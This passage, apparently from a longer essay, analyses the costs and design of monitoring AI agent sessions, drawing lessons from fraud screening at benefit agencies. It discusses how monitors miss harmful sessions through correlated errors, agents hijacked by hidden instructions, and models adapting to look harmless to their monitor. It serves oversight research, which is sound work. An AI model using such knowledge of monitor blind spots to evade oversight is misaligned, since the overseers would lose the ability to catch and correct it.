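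The correlation a company should expect is hard to estimate. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 openly available models judge whether simple claims were true, and found an average correlation of 0.25 between two models' errors. Those models were wrong far more often than once in 200 cases, so the figure may not apply to a monitor with a strict threshold. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation but hardly changed how often both accepted the same false claim. That rate fell from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method of reading the models' internal activity and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with another.

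Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between accurate models and between models from the same developer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested a system for grading written work in which a cheap model passes uncertain cases to a more expensive one. When the cheap model was confidently wrong, the expensive models gave the same answer 96% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if their errors were independent. The system saved money but was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single model. Grading essays is a different task from spotting misconduct, but a company that buys a second model to check the first should test how often the two make the same mistakes.

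Adding a different kind of check seems more promising than adding a different model. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested combinations of checks on 560 dangerous agent actions. Two AI models each missed 10.5% of the actions, and 5.2% were missed by both, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. When a set of fixed rules that missed 13.4% was combined with a model that missed 10.5%, only 1.3% were missed by both, about what would be expected from independent errors.

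Either check in Yang's test could stop an action, so misses shared by both checks mattered. They would also matter in the million-session example if the company added a second monitor to catch what the first missed. If the second monitor had the same recall as the first and their errors were independent, it would catch nine in ten of the missed sessions. If their errors overlapped as much as those of Yang's two models, it would catch about half, and it could add thousands of false flags.

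Fixed rules missed 53% of actions in areas they had not been written for, such as cloud systems. Yang also found that adding an extra set of rules reduced the rules' misses by a fifth, but the extra set caught nothing that a group of three AI models had let through. A company should therefore judge a new check by what it catches that existing checks miss.

HMRC's payroll check worked as a second screen because it drew on a record unrelated to airline passengers. An AI company could similarly compare a flagged session with a list of planned security tests, or with the permissions the user had granted. Either comparison would settle some flags that a second model, reading the same transcript, would probably misjudge in the same way as the first.

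### Letting a flagged session run, holding it or ending it

Suppose a harmful session does $20,000 of damage if it runs to the end. Finding it afterwards avoids a quarter of that damage, for example because the company can cancel stolen passwords. A review costs $50. Holding a harmless session costs its user $20 in lost time, and ending it costs $200 in lost work. These amounts are invented. Assume for now that the company has enough staff to review all 108 flags that pass the second screen.

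| What happens to flagged sessions | Damage by harmful sessions | Reviews | Cost to users of harmless sessions | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | $200,000 | $0 | $0 | $200,000 |
| They continue and staff review them afterwards | $159,500 | $5,400 | $0 | $164,900 |
| The company holds them until staff review them | $38,000 | $5,400 | $2,000 | $45,400 |
| The company ends them without review | $38,000 | $0 | $20,000 | $58,000 |
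| The company ends all 5,009 first-stage flags | $20,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,020,000 |

Holding is cheapest here, but not by much. Ending flagged sessions without review would be cheaper if a wrongly ended session cost its user less than about $74, or if reviewers mistakenly released more than about 8% of the harmful sessions they saw. Staying below 8% would be hard, given that radiologists in the hospital experiment missed 30% of the rare cancers.

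The policy in the last row, ending every session flagged at the first stage, is the equivalent of Robodebt. It stops the largest number of harmful sessions but does the most damage overall. It would make sense only if a harmful session did at least 556 times as much damage as wrongly ending a harmless one. Ending only the sessions still flagged after the second screen would make sense if a harmful session did at least 12 times as much damage.

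The company therefore needs separate thresholds for holding and ending a session. With these costs, holding a session for review is worthwhile if the probability of harm is above 0.35%. Ending it without review is better than holding it only if that probability is above about 72%. The average first-stage flag has a 0.18% probability of harm, which is too low to justify a hold. The average flag that remains after the second screen has a 7.5% probability, which justifies holding the session but not ending it without review.

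Holding a session prevents damage only if it happens in time. Pramod and colleagues give a monitor credit only if its first flag comes between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harmful task. In their transcripts, the median interval was 10 messages for one kind of misuse by users, and two messages when the agent had been hijacked by instructions hidden in material it read. An agent can produce two messages before a person has opened the file, so the software has to pause the session and let the reviewer decide whether to resume it.

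A reviewer who responds quickly may also lack a quick way to stop the agent. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident at OpenAI in which the monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the flag three minutes later. The run continued for another two and a half hours. Hiring more reviewers would have saved at most the three minutes before the review began.

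Holding sessions for review also requires a little spare review capacity. With 108 flags and 100 reviews a day, the backlog grows by eight sessions a day. After a year, it contains nearly 3,000 sessions, and the user of a newly held session waits about a month. With 120 reviews a day, spread around the clock, the simple queue formula gives an average wait of about two hours. If the company can't hire anyone, it could raise the second screen's threshold until about 90 flags a day remain, with a similar wait. It would lose a few correct flags, but probably fewer than if it let the queue grow.

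A hold can block only some of an agent's actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes forms of human oversight that go beyond approving or rejecting an action, such as marking irreversible actions, letting a person modify a proposed action, and redirecting an agent partway through a task. A company could let a flagged agent keep reading files and running tests, but hold any deletion or outgoing message until a person had reviewed it. This would disrupt the user's work less than a complete pause and still prevent most irreversible damage.

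### What the benefit cases suggest settling in advance

If the company keeps only 100 reviews a day, about eight flags go unread each day, and it has to decide what happens to them. DWP kept paying carers whose flags it had not read, while the Australian government sent bills to people whose flags had not been reviewed. For agents, a sensible default depends on what the session can do. A session that can only edit the user's own draft can continue, but one that can delete customer records should stay on hold even if the user complains.

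An unread flag also distorts the statistics if the company counts it as a success. One of Yang's models referred many dangerous actions to a human reviewer instead of blocking them. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those referrals are counted as caught, but 9.8% if they are counted as missed, as they should be when nobody reads them.

Flags also have to reach a system where someone can read them. The Next Web reports that when Anthropic ran contractor chats without its biological-weapons filters, a single setting had switched off both blocking and logging. Flagged chats never reached any review system, and Anthropic later had to go back to the raw transcripts to find them. Turning off blocking for trusted users may be reasonable, but it should be a separate decision from turning off logging.

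Old flags are worth keeping, even though most damage by an agent happens quickly. Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts did not find a January incident until August, according to The Next Web. DWP deleted unread flags on carers after 187 days, and that rule could have deleted a January flag before the search. A company monitoring agents can lower an old flag's priority for immediate action while keeping it as evidence. New flags about the same agent, user or type of task should move the case up the queue, which did not happen at DWP.

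HMRC relied on a pilot's results after changing the staff, the order of checks and the period searched. An AI company can make the same mistake by relying on earlier results after its agents' workload grows, even if its monitor hasn't changed. If its agents run two million sessions a day instead of one million, and everything else stays the same, the number of harmful sessions doubles from 10 to 20. 100 reviews still find about 7.5 of them, so the share found falls from 75% to 37%.

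A company that buys its second screen from another developer could miss a change in the model behind it. Yang asked for one version of an AI model and received another in 50 of 112 batches, and in 36 of those the only trace was a field recording which model had answered each request. After such a change, the company's old error rates would describe a model it was no longer using. It should log the model version with every verdict and measure the error rate again when the version changes. It should also remeasure it when its own agents start a new kind of work, since that may produce new kinds of false flag.

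A random audit by people is nearly useless at this base rate. The monitor misses one harmful session a day among about 995,000 unflagged ones. Reviewers who spent all 100 daily reviews on random unflagged sessions would find one missed session every 27 years on average. A slower, more thorough model could read 10,000 of these sessions a day and pass the few most suspicious to a person. It would read a missed session about every 100 days, but might not recognise it as harmful.

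The company will therefore depend on planted cases more than a benefit agency does. Pistillo and colleagues note that US airport screeners see images of fictitious weapons among their real X-rays and clinical laboratories must process samples with known results. They found no published test of this kind for the people who review flags at AI companies.

If the company used five of its 100 daily reviews on planted sessions, it would find about one fewer real harmful session every three days but gain 150 test results a month. If reviewers wrongly released 15 of those 150 sessions, the 95% confidence interval for their miss rate would run from about 6% to 16%. That would rule out a miss rate of 30%, but it would not show whether the rate is above 8%, the point at which ending sessions outright becomes cheaper.

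The number of reviews per person also needs a limit. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who makes no mistakes on the first 25 cases and then becomes two percentage points less accurate with each further case, until accuracy reaches 20%. On a set of 125 difficult actions, 42% of the dangerous ones got through when the monitor sent 64% of all actions to the reviewer, and 57% got through when it sent all of them. Turan stresses that this result follows from the assumed rate of fatigue, which nobody has yet measured in people who review agents. Still, the simulation makes it doubtful that one person could do 100 careful reviews in a day.

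*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends rotating people between tasks and not giving oversight to anyone who benefits if the agent's work is approved. Under the second rule, the user would not decide whether to resume a held session, at least when the damage could fall on somebody else. The reviewer could still ask the user what the agent was meant to do, much as a good benefits officer would phone a claimant.

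Reviewers also need a written definition of harm. Benefit reviewers already have a legal definition of an overpayment, although DWP misread it. Turan had three AI models play reviewers with different attitudes and label the same 125 actions. The pragmatic one labelled 87 actions safe, and the cautious one labelled only 45 safe. Human reviewers may differ less or more, but if they differ in a similar way, the company's measured precision will depend on who is on duty.

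### How far the comparison holds

One objection to learning from benefit agencies is that a model may adapt to its monitor. Fraudsters adapt too, but they mostly learn separately. A million sessions may all come from copies of one model, so if training makes that model harder to monitor, every session changes at once. The monitor could then catch planted cases based on old incidents but miss new misconduct. Also, nobody adapted to the checks in Yang's test, so the results don't show how well rules and models would complement each other against an opponent that did.

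However, a company controls how its models learn, unlike a benefits agency with its claimants, so it can avoid rewarding a model for looking harmless to the monitor. Some evidence suggests that small lapses are not disastrous. OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally graded the written reasoning of several released models during training. It found no clear loss in how well that reasoning could be monitored, though it could not rule out subtler effects and would expect a loss if the training pressure were strong enough. The possibility that models adapt is a good reason to measure the monitor's performance again after each round of training, but the arithmetic of flags and reviews still applies.

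Software can also do much more of the review than it could in a benefit office. An Australian officer had to obtain payslips from an employer, but most of the evidence about an agent is already in its transcript, and a model can read 5,000 transcripts a day. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, Google DeepMind has built a two-stage monitor similar to the one Anthropic uses against jailbreaks. Both look for misuse by users, which is easier to study than misconduct by the model itself.

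But the more alerts software dismisses, the less people know about its mistakes. According to Pistillo and colleagues, people at Anthropic review about 50 of roughly 100,000 flagged transcripts a week, after other models have filtered and summarised them. The company says it did not test the summaries and human reviews extensively. Software review can remove the shortage of reviewers only if the screens make sufficiently different mistakes. If they don't, the queue gets shorter because cases that people should have reviewed drop out of it, as happened when DWP's flags expired.

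Wrongly holding a session usually does less harm than wrongly stopping a benefit. The user can start again, do the task by hand or wait, whereas a family that loses a benefit may miss the rent. This is the best argument for letting an AI company hold sessions on much weaker evidence than HMRC had when it suspended Child Benefit. The argument is weaker when a hold delays repairs to a hospital's computer system or leaves a database half-moved and unusable. Closing a user's account is also more like stopping a benefit than holding one session is, particularly if the user's business depends on the account. The company should base its thresholds on the kind of work it is interrupting, and give users a quick way to object.

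The most serious difference is that one missed session could be catastrophic. In the example, reviewers miss about 900 harmful sessions a year. If one harmful session in 10,000 led to a catastrophe, the chance of at least one in a year would be about 9%. Reading all 5,009 first-stage flags every day, with no mistakes, would only reduce this to about 4%, because the monitor itself misses one harmful session a day. No affordable number of reviewers can make up for the monitor's misses, so a company that takes the risk seriously also has to limit what its agents can access.

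This difference can be overstated, because a catastrophe might require several sessions, which would give the monitor several chances. If five sessions were necessary and reviewers had an independent 75% chance of finding each, they would miss all five about once in 1,000 attempts. However, sessions with the same purpose may well go undetected for the same reason. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) makes this point about safeguards in general. Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time still leave a 10% risk if they always fail together.

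Even when a catastrophe is possible, ranking flagged sessions by the expected benefit of reviewing them is better than sending every odd session to a person. If reviewers are short of time, each additional false flag takes attention from another case, and they may skim the dangerous one. With ranking, a session with access to a power company's controls can go to the top of the list even if it has only a 1% chance of being harmful.
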